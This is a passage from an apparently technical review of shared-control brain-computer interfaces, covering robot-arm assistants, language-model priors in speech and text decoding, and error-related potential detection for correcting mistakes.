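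Now suppose the hand is between the two objects, with the cup to its left and the phone to its right. The user pushes towards the phone at +1. The assistant has wrongly settled on the cup and pushes at −1, with a weight of 0.6. The arm's movement is

0.4 × (+1) + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

so the arm creeps towards the cup while the user pushes the other way as hard as they can. When both commands are equally strong, the assistant overrules the user at any weight above 0.5. If a noisy decoder reads the user's full effort as only +0.5, the assistant overrules them at any weight above a third. The same setting therefore leaves people with weak signals less able to object.

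A system could arrive at a weight of 0.6 by setting α equal to its 60% confidence in a guess. Even if that confidence is well calibrated, the guess is wrong four times in ten, and each time the arm moves against the user's intent. A safer rule keeps the weight at zero until confidence is well above one half, and caps it at a level where the user can still stop the arm. The cap also limits how much the system can help, and the people who need the lowest cap are often those who need the most help.

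The assistant can also reinforce its own mistake. If it infers the goal from the arm's position, it counts the movement caused by its own push towards the cup as evidence that the user wants the cup. Its confidence then rises, and it pushes harder. Dragan and Srinivasa list this loop between prediction and the user's behaviour among the challenges for shared control. Inferring the goal from the user's commands alone would avoid counting the assistant's push as evidence.

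Muelling and colleagues use the hand's actual position but add a safeguard. When the two commands differ greatly, the user's command gets enough extra weight for the user to break away from the assistance. But noise also makes the commands differ, so noisy decoding could give control back to the decoder. Acting only on disagreement that lasts for several readings would filter out short bursts of noise, though the user would take longer to break away.

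In the experiments, "confidence" meant how far the hand had come along its approach to an object, not how likely the user was to want that object. The assistant therefore took more control as the hand neared the most likely object, whether its probability was 95% or 55%. This is reasonable with one object on the table, but risky when several are close together.

### Helping before the goal is known

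An assistant doesn't have to pick a goal before it helps. The method in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) considers every possible goal and chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ_g b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the arm's position, a is a candidate movement and u is the user's command. Q_g is the cost of making that movement and then completing the task, if g is the goal. One way to calculate Q_g is to assume the user stops steering and the robot finishes alone.

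The hand is back at the edge of the table, 50 cm from both the cup and the phone, and the user is equally likely to want either. Moving 10 cm straight ahead leaves the hand 42.4 cm from each object. Moving 10 cm directly towards the cup leaves it 40 cm from the cup and 48.2 cm from the phone, an average of 44.1 cm. The assistant therefore moves straight ahead, which helps whichever object the user wants. An assistant that contributed to the movement only once it had a confident guess would do nothing here.

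An assistant that minimises expected cost can still overrule the user. Suppose the hand has moved 40 cm ahead, so that the cup is 30 cm to its left and the phone 30 cm to its right. If there is a 60% probability that the user wants the cup, moving 10 cm left reduces the expected distance to the target from 30 cm to 28 cm. An assistant that counts only distance will go left even if the user is pushing right. But the cost in the formula can depend on u, so a designer can add a penalty for moving against the user. A penalty equivalent to 3 cm raises the cost of going left to 31 cm, compared with 30 cm for staying still, so the arm waits while the user's push changes the probabilities.

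The method never acts to gain information, because it calculates each Q_g as though the goal will be known for certain after the present movement. Under that assumption, a question or a revealing movement of the kind Gopinath and colleagues tested is penalized and brings no benefit. A full POMDP would count the benefit of gaining information, but the approximation is fast enough to respond to every user command. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* cites work in other fields where the approximation performed about as well as methods that deliberately seek information.

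This works for shared control because the user keeps steering, which supplies more information without extra effort. It is likely to fail when the steering doesn't distinguish the goals. If the decoder can't tell "left" from "right", the assistant will bring the hand to a point between the cup and the phone and have no basis for moving it toward either one.

*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes an assistant that gives the user more control at decision points. The assistant represents each option, such as a goal or a way around an obstacle, as a bell-shaped curve over directions around a circle. When the options agree, the combined curve has one peak and the assistant can lead. When the�combined curve has several peaks, the user has reached a decision point and the assistant yields. This protects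 the user's choice, but a user with a poor decoder gets the least help when steering matters most.

### How much assistance added in trials

Muelling and colleagues tested their assistant with two people with tetraplegia who had electrodes implanted in the brain. One had used the BCI for two and a half years, the other for two months. They steered a robot hand in three dimensions and opened and closed it, while the assistant controlled its orientation. The system located objects by matching depth camera data to a library of 3D models with predefined grasps. Each participant had to pick up a block or ball and carry it to a raised surface within two minutes, without being told when the assistant was on.

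*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), a UCLA study, tested a "copilot" with EEG. Three of the four participants had no motor impairment. The fourth was paralysed from the waist down and controlled the system by attempting leg movements. In the simpler of two robot-arm tasks, participants had to move one of four blocks to one of four crosses. A camera system searched the table for anything matching the words "small cube" or "cross", but had no information about which block or cross the participant had to use. The copilot lowered the robot's hand as it neared a candidate, and automatically picked up or put down a block when the hand was within 2.54 cm of the candidate's centre.

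In *Shared Robotic Arm Control Using an Augmented Reality Brain-Computer Interface*, Kokorin, Zehra and colleagues had 18 healthy people steer a robot arm by looking at flickering patterns. A headset displayed five patterns around the robot's hand, one for each direction of movement. Every 0.2 seconds, the system used the last second of EEG to decode which pattern the person was looking at. Participants had to touch an orange object without hitting any of three grey ones, in 24 trials under direct control and 24 with an assistant. The assistant predicted which of the four objects they wanted, and its share of control over the arm grew with its confidence in that prediction.

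| Participants and task | Success under direct control | Success with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two implanted users, one object at a time | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| EEG user with paralysis, four blocks and four crosses | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Three able-bodied EEG users, same task | 25 of 80 | 63 of 80 |
| Eighteen able-bodied users of flickering patterns, four objects | 40.5% | 76.6% |

The gains are large. Three people with paralysis never completed the task without the assistant, but sometimes or usually completed it with the assistant. The two implanted users also found the tasks easier with help, rating difficulty at 8.8 and 7.8 out of 10 under direct control and at 2.4 and 3.2 with the assistant. A fuller report of the flickering-pattern experiment, *Semi-Autonomous Continuous Robotic Arm Control Using an Augmented Reality Brain-Computer Interface*, adds that the hand's path was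 26.8% shorter with the assistant and that participants reported less workload.

Not all of these results show that the assistant inferred the user's goal well. With only one object on the table, the implanted users' assistant only had to work out the grasp. Under direct control, the more experienced user grasped the object in 13 of 15 attempts, but then dropped it or couldn't carry it to the platform. They lacked a steady grip, which the assistant supplied by squeezing the object until it received a strong signal to let go. It also steadied the hand above the platform. The less experienced user couldn't grasp anything under direct control, so guidance towards the object probably mattered more.

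In a separate, direct test of goal inference, the experimenter named one of two blocks placed 10 to 31 cm apart, and the less experienced implanted user had to pick it up. The user succeeded in 32 of 36 attempts, and only one of the four failures came from a wrong guess about the goal. That is encouraging, but with so few trials the true rate of wrong guesses could be as high as about 14%. The average grasp took 17.6 seconds, and the slowest took 110.

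The assistant also needed a clear camera view. In another task, the experienced implanted user had two minutes to carry a block across the table as many times as possible, and the experimenter put it back after each transfer. In the first session, the user averaged 5 transfers with help and 4 without. Sometimes the arm blocked the camera, or the user moved before the software had located the block again. In the next session, the researchers asked the user to wait for the camera and made it harder to open the hand accidentally. The user then made 4 and 7 transfers with help, and 1 and 0 without. Part of the assistant's success therefore came from the user adapting to it.

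The UCLA copilot inferred which block the user wanted by choosing whichever candidate the hand came close to. An earlier version also required the decoded direction of travel to favour that candidate. When the participant with paralysis used that version, it twice failed to put a block down on a cross the hand had reached and once picked up the wrong block. With EEG this noisy, position was a better guide to intent than direction, because position adds up many readings.

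That participant's 10 successes in 32 trials are still well above chance. If the arm had moved a random block to a random cross in every trial, it would have matched the right pair about once in 16 trials, or twice in 32, so the participant's signals influenced the choice. Neuroscience News' *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement* reports that he also moved all four blocks to their assigned crosses in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, which he couldn't do without it. He could correct mistakes along the way by picking a block up from the wrong cross.

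A different copilot helped with a cursor task and raised the same participant's rate of hitting targets 3.9-fold. The task had eight possible targets, always at the same points on a circle around the centre. This regular layout, which a web page full of links lacks, gives a copilot trained for the task a strong prior about where the cursor is going.

A copilot also can't replace a missing signal. The UCLA team tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each, found that the decoder couldn't read their attempted leg movements well, and did not continue with them. Other mental tasks might have worked better. But the results describe a person whose signals suited the system. He could also still use his arms, unlike many of the people who most need a robotic arm.

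### When the wanted goal is not on the list

In all these trials, the users' goals were on the assistant's list of possible goals, but at home many won't be. The probabilities over the list always add up to 100%, so an object missing from it gets none, and evidence for that object counts toward the listed ones instead.

This example returns to the table, where the cup and phone are the only listed objects. The user steers the hand 30 cm in a straight line towards the phone, towards a pen 15 cm to the right of the phone, or towards a drawer handle directly to the right of the hand's starting point. The last column adds a third option, "something else", which starts with the same probability as each object and fits any movement as well as an object would fit a movement that reached it with a 5 cm detour.

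| What the user is reaching for | Posterior for the phone, two objects listed | Posterior for the phone, with "something else" added |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 96% | 60% |
| Pen | 97% | 58% |
| Drawer handle | 96% | 18% |

With only the phone and the cup listed, the assistant's confidence in the phone is close to 100% in every case, and slightly higher when the user wants the pen, which isn't listed. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't help, because the assistant only compares the phone with the cup and doesn't measure how well the phone explains the movement.

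Adding "something else" lets the assistant recognize a reach for the drawer handle, because the hand's path is a poor route to either listed object. It doesn't help with the pen, because the first 30 cm of the way there is also a good route to the phone. It also reduces confidence when the user wants the phone, so help arrives later. If noise makes the user's movements wander, "something else" will gain probability even when they want a listed object, so the people who depend most on the assistant would lose its help most often.

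The effect on the user depends on the design. A blending assistant would pull the hand towards the phone, and the user would have to steer against it to reach the pen. With the UCLA copilot, the user could steer to an unlisted object far from any block but could not pick it up. The copilot set the hand's height by the distance to the nearest candidate, so the hand would stay about 11 cm above gripping height.

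Some users gain little from falling back to direct control. In the first two rows of the trial results, three people with paralysis completed none of their 62 attempts with it. They could break away from the assistant's guess but still couldn't complete what they wanted to do, so they can do little with the arm beyond the listed goals.

Designers can make the list longer. The UCLA system finds objects from a text description, so it can search for things other than cubes and crosses. Muelling and colleagues also built a version without a library of models. It divides the camera's 3D image into objects and simulates the robot's hand to find places to grip them. They used it to clear a cluttered table, but with a motion-tracking game controller instead of a BCI. Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) reports that a member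 of the UCLA team expects that more general models could greatly expand the copilot's ability to infer intent. For now, as Farhadi and colleagues note, learned models of intent often perform poorly on intentions that were not in their training data.

A longer list also makes each guess harder. Suppose two objects are 10 cm apart and the user steers straight at one of them from 50 cm away. With the same settings as before, the posterior probability of the right object is only 53% after the hand has moved 30 cm, and 63% after 45 cm. The assistant becomes sure only when the hand has almost arrived. An assistant that minimises expected cost can still help with most of the journey, because the movement towards either object is nearly the same. The UCLA rule would have trouble with objects less than about 5 cm apart, because the zones that trigger a grasp would overlap.

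An assistant that recognised every object on the table could still miss some goals, because the user may want to do something unexpected with a familiar object. The assistant that Muelling and colleagues built turned a door handle automatically once the hand had gripped it. This let the experienced implanted user, who couldn't control the hand's rotation, open a door four times in one session. Another feature tilted a drink when the hand brought it to a bowl, and turned the user's sideways commands into pouring. An operator with a game controller emptied the container in all ten trials. But a person who was only moving a full can past the bowl might pour it out with their next sideways command.

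### Help that needs no list of goals

Some assistance, such as a firm grip or obstacle avoidance, works whatever the user wants. *Making the most of context-awareness in brain-computer interfaces*, by Saeedi, Carlson and colleagues, describes a telepresence robot, a mobile screen and camera, that people steer by imagining movements. The user can send "left" or "right", and the robot drives forward if it receives neither. Infrared sensors detect obstacles up to 30 cm away. Without shared control, the robot stops at an obstacle and waits for a command. With shared control, it steers around the obstacle and carries on, which requires no information about the user's destination. People with motor disabilities performed about as well using the brain-computer interface with shared control as they did using two buttons without it.

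Wheelchairs are harder because users sometimes want to drive up to an obstacle, such as a desk, and stop there. The same paper reviews a wheelchair that treats any obstacle directly ahead as a possible target. This removes the need for a list of targets, but the wheelchair would also treat a visitor standing in the way as one. The researchers compared an assistant that only refined the user's turns with one that also avoided obstacles and lined up with doorways before receiving any command. In a cluttered office, the second assistant was faster, stopped less often and needed only two thirds as many commands from the user. Participants used two buttons in place of a BCI, so the test did not show how well the wheelchair would handle wrong commands from a decoder.

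A device can also adapt to how well it is receiving the user's signals. Saeedi, Chavarriaga and colleagues, in *Adaptive assistance for brain-computer interfaces by online prediction of command reliability*, used the first 0.6 to 1.5 seconds of EEG to predict whether an imagined movement would take a long time to decode. Given one fast and one slow command, the predictor picked out the slow one about 80% of the time. A moving robot might pass a doorway before it has decoded "right", so it can reduce its speed when the predictor flags a slow command.

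Five healthy people tested the idea in a game where they slid a platform left or right to catch a parachutist. With a fixed time limit of 2.0 to 3.7 seconds, depending on the person, they succeeded in 53% of trials. When the game allowed 8 seconds for any command it predicted would be slow, they succeeded in 76% and reported less workload. However, the researchers had set each person's fixed limit at the cutoff between their fast and slow commands, so slow commands were bound to fail. In earlier sessions, the same people averaged 85% with 8 seconds for every command. Allowing the longer time throughout was therefore at least as accurate as predicting which commands would be slow. Prediction is worthwhile only where waiting causes problems, as it does for the robot at the doorway.

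The predictor also used information that wouldn't be available in daily life. Saeedi and colleagues built one version for "left" and another for "right", and the game's cue determined which to use. Outside the game, the device would have to identify the user's command before it could predict how long identifying it would take. The predictor also needs the start time of the attempt, which a self-paced BCI has to detect for itself.

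The predictions can at least stay accurate for months. In *Long-Term Stable Control of Motor-Imagery BCI by a Locked-in User*, a person who had lost almost all movement (incomplete locked-in syndrome) played a similar game over 11 months. One second of EEG predicted slow commands about as well as it had in the healthy participants, and success was again higher than in a fixed condition. Performance remained stable for several months without anyone refitting the decoder or the predictor.

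## Language models that complete what the signal leaves open

When a device produces text, a language model supplies words that the brain signal leaves uncertain, much as a robot arm's assistant adds movement to the user's commands. But someone steering an arm can see it drift towards the wrong cup and correct it, whereas a wrong word appears all at once and may look normal.

### How a decoder combines the signal with the prior

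Most speech BCIs decode phonemes first and then use a language model to assemble them into sentences, according to *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025). The language model is often an n-gram model, which estimates probabilities from how often short sequences of words or letters occur in a large collection of text. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) use a 5-gram model, based on sequences of five, to improve sentences that two people typed by attempting finger movements.

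The decoder gives each candidate text a score:

score(text) = P(signal | text) × P(text)^λ

The first factor measures how well the text explains the brain signal. P(text) is the language model's prior, weighted by λ. When λ is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and when λ is 0, the decoder ignores the language model. The decoder chooses the text with the highest score.

A weight of 1 would be best if both factors were accurate, but both tend to be off. A decoder that treats correlated brain readings as independent exaggerates the signal, so the prior may need more weight. The prior may need less if the decoder is a neural network trained on ordinary sentences, because the network has already learned some of the prior and the formula counts that part twice. Engineers usually try several weights on held-out sentences and keep the one that produces the fewest errors.

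Suppose a user has a friend called Wren and tries to say "Ask Wren to come". "Wren" and "when" differ only in their first sound. The signal favours "Wren" by 3 to 1, but the language model gives "Ask when to come" 100 times the probability. If the language model has full weight, "when" wins by 100/3, or about 33 to 1. At a weight of 0.2, the language model's advantage shrinks to 100^0.2, or about 2.5 to 1, and "Wren" wins by about 1.2 to 1. The two words tie at a weight of about 0.24.

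Lowering the language model's weight for everyone would be a mistake. If the 3 to 1 and 100 to 1 odds are both accurate, the speaker means "when" in about 33 of every 34 such cases, and a weight of 0.2 would get all 33 wrong to get the other one right. Choosing the weight that makes the fewest errors will therefore favour the common word. The average error rate will be low, but the decoder will get "Wren" wrong every time the signal is this weak.

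Repeating the sentence won't help if the device treats each attempt as new, because the prior will outweigh the signal every time. If the device combined the attempts, and they were independent, the signal's support for the name would triple with each try, from 3:1 on the first to 243:1 on the fifth, enough to overcome the prior's 100:1 odds for "when". Changing the prior is quicker. If the device learns that this user often mentions Wren, and the prior odds for "when" fall from 100:1 to 2:1, the name wins on the first try, even with the prior at full weight.

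A single weight also assumes that the decoder's confidence is equally reliable for every word. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* finds that current systems are poorly calibrated and can't reliably distinguish their correct predictions from their wrong ones. If some of the signal's "3 to 1" readings should be 30 to 1 and others carry no information, the language model will override the user in some cases where the signal was right and follow the signal in others where it was noise.

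### Names, negations and unusual wishes

Names are prone to decoding errors because the prior for any one name is low, but negations are prone to them for a different reason. "I can take the tablet" and "I can't take the tablet" are both ordinary sentences, so the prior may favour one only mildly. They also sound alike, so the signal may not separate them. When that happens, the language model chooses based on how often people say each sentence, which has no bearing on whether this person can swallow a tablet. If it chooses wrongly, the decoded message is the opposite of what the person meant.

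When a user wants something unusual, the language model's prior strongly favours the wrong message. A user who wants the heating off in January, for example, has to overcome a model that gives a higher probability to wanting it on. A carer could have guessed the usual request without any device, so the user most needs the device for the messages that the prior suppresses. In their survey of the field, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping low-probability choices available for names, negation and unusual expressions.

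These errors are also hard to notice. If the screen shows "Ask wxen to come", a reader can see that something has gone wrong and will ask or work it out. People are good at this. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* describes an experiment in which people could edit sentences with mismatched singulars and plurals, and about 90% of the responses targeted the mismatch. "Ask when to come" contains no visible error, so a reader has nothing to repair and will probably answer the wrong question.

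The user might catch the error, but only by checking the text. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that some dictation tools already use a language model to clean up and reformat speech, and that the speaker may never proofread what the tool sends. Its literature search found no study of the drawbacks of this rewriting. A BCI user who is talking to someone in the room has even less time to proofread.

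Standard accuracy figures don't distinguish visible errors from invisible ones. "Ask wxen to come" and "Ask when to come" each have one wrong word in four, so both have a word error rate of 25%. A language model that turned every visible error into an invisible one would leave that rate unchanged.

### When a model rewrites the whole message

In August 2026, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues posted two preprints on medRxiv about how much language models contribute to BCI text. The first tested free rewriting, in which a model receives faulty text and outputs a guess at what the writer meant. Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026) reports that the researchers added simulated typing errors to messages and had 20 open-weight models correct them, producing more than 4.2 million outputs. They measured "intent drift", the share of outputs whose meaning had changed.

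Some of the text came from message banking, in which people with ALS save phrases they expect to need. The models changed the meaning of 2.2% of these messages when there were no typing errors, and 60.3% when 40% of characters were wrong. Across the tests, each 10-percentage-point rise in the character error rate multiplied the odds of a change in meaning by 2.30.

The 60.3% is less surprising given how little text survives. If 40% of characters are wrong at random, only about 8% of five-letter words remain intact, so the model has to invent much of the message. The 2.2% is more troubling, because those messages were already correct and a rewrite could only harm them. About 220 of the sentences T15 produces each day are correct from the start. If a rewriting model altered these at the same 2.2% rate, it would change the meaning of about five a day.

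The models also gave each output a confidence score. A randomly chosen faithful output had a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one 83% of the time, so the scores are useful for ranking. They are poor as probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.32. Among outputs with a score of 90% or more, 28.4% were unfaithful, so a device that spoke every such message would say something the user didn't mean more than a quarter of the time.

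Restricting the models helped only partly. Gorenshtein and colleagues tried rules that made the models edit conservatively or abstain, and the best rule still changed the meaning of 18 messages in 100. They also found that rewriting turned more messages into fluent errors than it rescued once 20 to 30% of the characters were wrong. That threshold holds only if a fluent error is no worse than the garbled text it replaced. If a listener can ask about garbled text but acts on a fluent mistake, a designer might require three rescues for every new error, and rewriting would have to stop at a lower character error rate.

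The percentages are uncertain. On a panel of 2,281 items, an ensemble of AI models agreed only moderately with the consensus of human judges, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning is partly a matter of opinion. The typing errors were simulated, and no user was there to reject a bad rewrite. The trend is steep enough to hold despite these limitations, but the rates shouldn't be read as forecasts for patients.

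### When a model only weighs single letters

The second preprint, *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, examined a far more limited use of language models, in P300 spellers. The language model supplies the starting odds for each character, and every flash then updates them. Each update uses two bell curves of EEG scores, one for flashes that include the character the user wants and one for flashes that don't.

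The main drawback of a strong letter prior is that unlikely letters take longer to type. The typing system in *Improved Inference and Autotyping in EEG-based BCI Typing Systems* shows 28 symbols one at a time, at 2.5 a second, and types a symbol when its posterior exceeds 90%. A letter with a prior of 30% reaches that threshold when the EEG multiplies its odds by 21. A letter with a prior of 0.1% needs a factor of about 9,000. If each pass through the symbols multiplies the odds of the right letter by 4, the likely letter takes three passes, or 34 seconds, and the unlikely one takes seven, or 78 seconds. Rare names are therefore slow to spell, but the user can still type them by continuing to look for each letter.

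That protection disappears if the prior alone can cross the threshold. After a "q", a language model may give "u" a probability above 90% before the first flash, so the system would type "u" even for someone spelling "Qatar". A designer can prevent this by requiring a minimum amount of evidence from the brain for every letter.

People with ALS have used letter priors at home. In *Online BCI typing using language model classifiers*, five of six patients typed at least six characters a minute with over 84% accuracy, and a language model improved offline results for all six. These results don't show how much of the text came from the patients.

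Gorenshtein and colleagues tried to measure how much the language model and the brain signal each contribute to the decoded letters. According to Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026), they re-decoded 3,373 recorded selections by 47 people with ALS, using 25 language priors that ranged from simple 5-grams to models with 46.7 billion parameters. On average, the prior accounted for 8.6% of the shift in the letter probabilities and the signal for 91.4%. In 4.4% of selections, the combined system chose the right character when the signal alone would have chosen a wrong one.

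One way to understand a share of 8.6% is on a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply the odds are added instead. If the EEG multiplies a letter's odds by 1,000 and the language model doubles them, the language model contributes about 9% of the total. In the "Wren" example, the signal contributed a factor of 3 and the prior a factor of 100, so the prior contributed about 81% of the total on the same scale.

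The brain signal accounted for more than nine tenths of the output, so the 4.4% is evidence against the "illusion of neural control" that Yesil Science takes it to show. But the median share of the language model's prior was only 2.9%, well below the mean, so a minority of cases relied on it much more heavily, probably those with weak signals. Small effects on letters also add up over words. If the letters that the prior corrected are spread evenly, about one five-letter word in five contains at least one. Judging the net benefit would also require counting the letters that the signal had right and the prior made wrong.

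The two preprints tested different tasks, which may be why they seem to conflict. In the speller, the language model could only shift the odds among a few dozen characters, and EEG from many flashes could outweigh it. In the rewriting test, the model received only finished text, which didn't show when a wrong "x" had barely beaten an "r" in the decoder. Nothing limited how far the model could move from what the user had entered. The preprints also used different measures, one counting contributions to single letters and the other counting whole messages, where one wrong word can change the meaning.

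The input also mattered. The spelling data came from real patients, while the highest drift rates came from messages with four in ten characters wrong. However the designer connects it, a language model is fairly safe while the signal is strong but supplies most of the message as the signal fades. With fusion, though, the decoder can still calculate how much of the message came from the signal and warn the user when that share is low.

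### Offering phrases instead of replacing them

A language model can also suggest text and leave the decision to the user. *ChatBCI* (Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh, 2024) describes a P300 speller with a grid of 40 keys: 26 letters, four function keys and ten suggestions from GPT-3.5. The software requests new suggestions after every change to the text. A user who has spelled "I would" may see "like" and select it the same way as a letter. If none of the ten suggestions fits, the user can keep spelling from the same screen.

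In November 2026, the same university, Rutgers, announced ChatBCI-Assist, which offers whole phrases as well as words. 张 (2026), in *无需逐字拼写*, gives the example of a user who wants to say "I want water" and accepts a suggestion like "please pour me a glass of water". The model runs on a local computer, so private messages no longer have to cross the internet, as they did with ChatBCI. Łysoń (2026), in *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI*, adds that the researchers adapted the model to the needs of people with ALS and let the number of flashes vary with the evidence.

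Other systems let the language model edit the decoded text without the user's confirmation. Brain2Qwerty v2 decodes sentences from magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) describes tests on nine people who typed 22,000 sentences during recording. The decoder turns brain activity into characters and then into words. *Text Without Typing* explains that a fine-tuned language model corrects the words in the last step.

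| System and task | Result | Who makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBCI, copying a sentence | 62% less time and 53% fewer selections than spelling by letter | User |
| ChatBCI, improvising a sentence | 8.5 characters a minute, 81% fewer selections | User |
| ChatBCI-Assist, copying exactly | 19.7 characters a minute, nearly twice the speed of dictionary prediction | User |
| ChatBCI-Assist, conveying the meaning | 30.7 characters a minute, nearly three times the speed of dictionary prediction | User |
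| Brain2Qwerty v2, decoding typed sentences | 39% of words wrong on average | Language model |

The gains in speed come from getting more text out of each choice. When improvising with ChatBCI, participants produced about five characters per selection, which at 8.5 characters a minute means fewer than two selections a minute. Łysoń likewise notes that ChatBCI-Assist's tripled speed does not mean the computer reads the brain three times as fast. Characters per minute also counts wordiness as speed. "Please pour me a glass of water" has 31 characters and "I want water" has 12, but both express the same request. Even the best figure, 30.7 characters a minute, is only about six words a minute, compared with the 56 that T15 averages with his implant.

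Fewer selections also mean fewer chances for error, which may matter as much as speed when the decoder is noisy. If the speller decodes each selection correctly 90% of the time, a user who spells the 12 characters of "I want water" has a 28% chance of getting them all right. A user who spells three letters and then picks the whole phrase makes four selections and has a 66% chance.

The evidence is still preliminary. The ChatBCI study had seven participants and the ChatBCI-Assist study had ten, all healthy. The researchers have yet to test ChatBCI-Assist with people who have ALS. *Large Language Models Integrated into Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication and Control*, a review of nine studies, found that language models consistently made communication faster and less tiring. It also lists invented text and unprompted corrections as safety problems, and notes a gap between improvements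 in simulation and live clinical tests.

Offering choices can also change a message. Participants in ChatBCI's improvising task had no set sentence to reproduce, so nobody could check whether the suggestions had steered them away from what they would otherwise have said. Steering is likely when one wording takes a single selection and another takes twenty, and the language model's suggestions determine which wordings are quick to select. A tired user may approve "please pour me a glass of water" even though they wanted it cold, with a straw, from someone else.

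A model adapted to care needs makes this worse when the user wants to say anything else. It will suggest asking for water or a pillow when the user wants to argue about politics. *MindChat* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, using GPT-4o to suggest word and sentence completions that fit the context as the user spells. Context helps when the user is answering a question, but does little when they want to change the subject.

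Small interface rules can also change the meaning of a sentence. In ChatBCI, a selected suggestion replaces everything after the last space. This works when the user has spelled "b" and picks "buy". But if the user has spelled "I do not" and picks "want" before entering a space, the rule as published turns the sentence into "I do want". The user can see on the screen that "not" is gone, but restoring it takes several more selections.

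### Making the model's part visible

A decoder doesn't have to use the same approach, whether fusing, rewriting or offering, for every word. If it keeps the signal and the prior separate, it can compare the top word with and without the language model. If the top word is the same, the decoder can print it. If the language model changes the top word from "Wren" to "when", the decoder can print "when" and show "Wren" beside it as an alternative. Asking the user would be unnecessary 33 times in 34 here, while checking an alternative on the screen takes only a glance. T15's correction screen also offers alternatives, but only after the sentence has ended and he has noticed a mistake.

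The device is justified in asking the user a question when it is unsure whether a sentence contains a negation. Suppose the decoder gives "I can take the tablet" a probability of 90% and "I can't take the tablet" 10%, and that saying the opposite of what the user means carries a loss of 40, the same as the wrong grasp of the hot tea. Speaking at once has an expected loss of 4.0. Asking first has an expected loss of 1.94 under the earlier assumptions about questions, including that answers are read with 90% accuracy. The device could ask whenever the two leading candidates differ by a "not" and the less likely one has a probability of more than a few per cent.

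Paraphrases need a different kind of disclosure because the user never produced the words. Khajehnejad and colleagues want systems that paraphrase or predict to label their output as "co-expression" and to let users limit completion, see the model's revisions and undo them quickly. Few people will care who chose the wording of a request for water, but for a will, a medical consent or an apology, the user may want a mode in which the device prints only what the signal supports and leaves gaps for the rest.

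Undoing a change quickly also protects later sentences if the system retrains its decoder on text that a language model has corrected, as the system in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* does.

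## Correcting mistakes with the brain's own error signals

When people see a device do the wrong thing, their brains involuntarily produce a characteristic response, the error-related potential (ErrP), within about half a second. A device that detects this response can cancel the mistake before the user takes the deliberate action usually needed to undo it, such as selecting a delete key or looking at a button.

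### What an ErrP looks like

An ErrP is a series of small voltage swings, strongest over the top and front of the head. Its timing depends on who made the mistake. When people press a wrong button themselves, a negative swing follows within 50 to 100 milliseconds. When a BCI makes the mistake, the response comes later because the user has to see the result first. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews cursor experiments in which the difference between responses to wrong and right moves had a positive peak at about 200 milliseconds, a larger negative peak at 250 and another positive peak at 320. The ErrP probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that is involved in monitoring the results of actions.

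Because these times vary, a detector has to learn the response for a particular task, and preferably for a particular person. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, compared published ErrPs and could not match each kind of mistake to one set of peaks. For example, one study of spellers found the negative peak at 250 milliseconds, and another found it at 350. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite trained detectors that worked just as well several months later.

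### Finding it in a single trial

An ErrP is easy to see when averaged over many trials, but a correction system has to detect it in a single trial, where other brain activity largely hides it. *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder, 2012) describes a typical solution. Each time the speller shows a result, the software averages the voltage at each of 57 electrodes over about five time windows between 150 and 900 milliseconds later. With five windows, this gives 285 numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a cut-off. It learns the weights from trials in which the researchers know whether the speller was right.

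Two rates describe how well this works: the share of mistakes the detector catches, s, and the share of correct results that set off a false alarm, f. Lowering the cut-off score for an alarm raises both. Overall accuracy can mislead because mistakes are usually in the minority. If a speller is right 80% of the time, a detector that never raises an alarm is also right 80% of the time. The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct result, so guessing gives 0.5.

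Training an error detector also requires enough examples of mistakes. Schmidt and colleagues' speller produced about four results a minute, so collecting 300 examples took more than an hour, and only about a fifth of those were errors. To collect examples faster, they had participants choose letters by pressing a key, and the computer deliberately got about 15% wrong. A detector trained this way had an AUC of 0.79 in the real speller, compared with 0.90 for one trained on live spelling. This method also wouldn't work for the many people who need a BCI but can't press a key.

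### The correction loop

Schmidt and colleagues' speller shows six groups of characters in turn, and the user waits for the group that contains the letter they want. A decoder uses the brain's responses to pick a group. The screen then shows that group for one second while the detector checks the EEG for an ErrP. If it finds one, a red X appears and the speller runs the same sequence again. If not, the speller repeats the process with the individual characters in the group. When the detector misses a wrong group, the user can select a symbol that leads back to the groups. When it misses a wrong letter, they have to select backspace.

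After an alarm, a speller can delete the letter it has just printed or replace it with the decoder's second choice. A cursor can return to its previous position, and a robot can switch to another object. Any of these actions can also spoil a correct result.

### When automatic cancelling helps a speller

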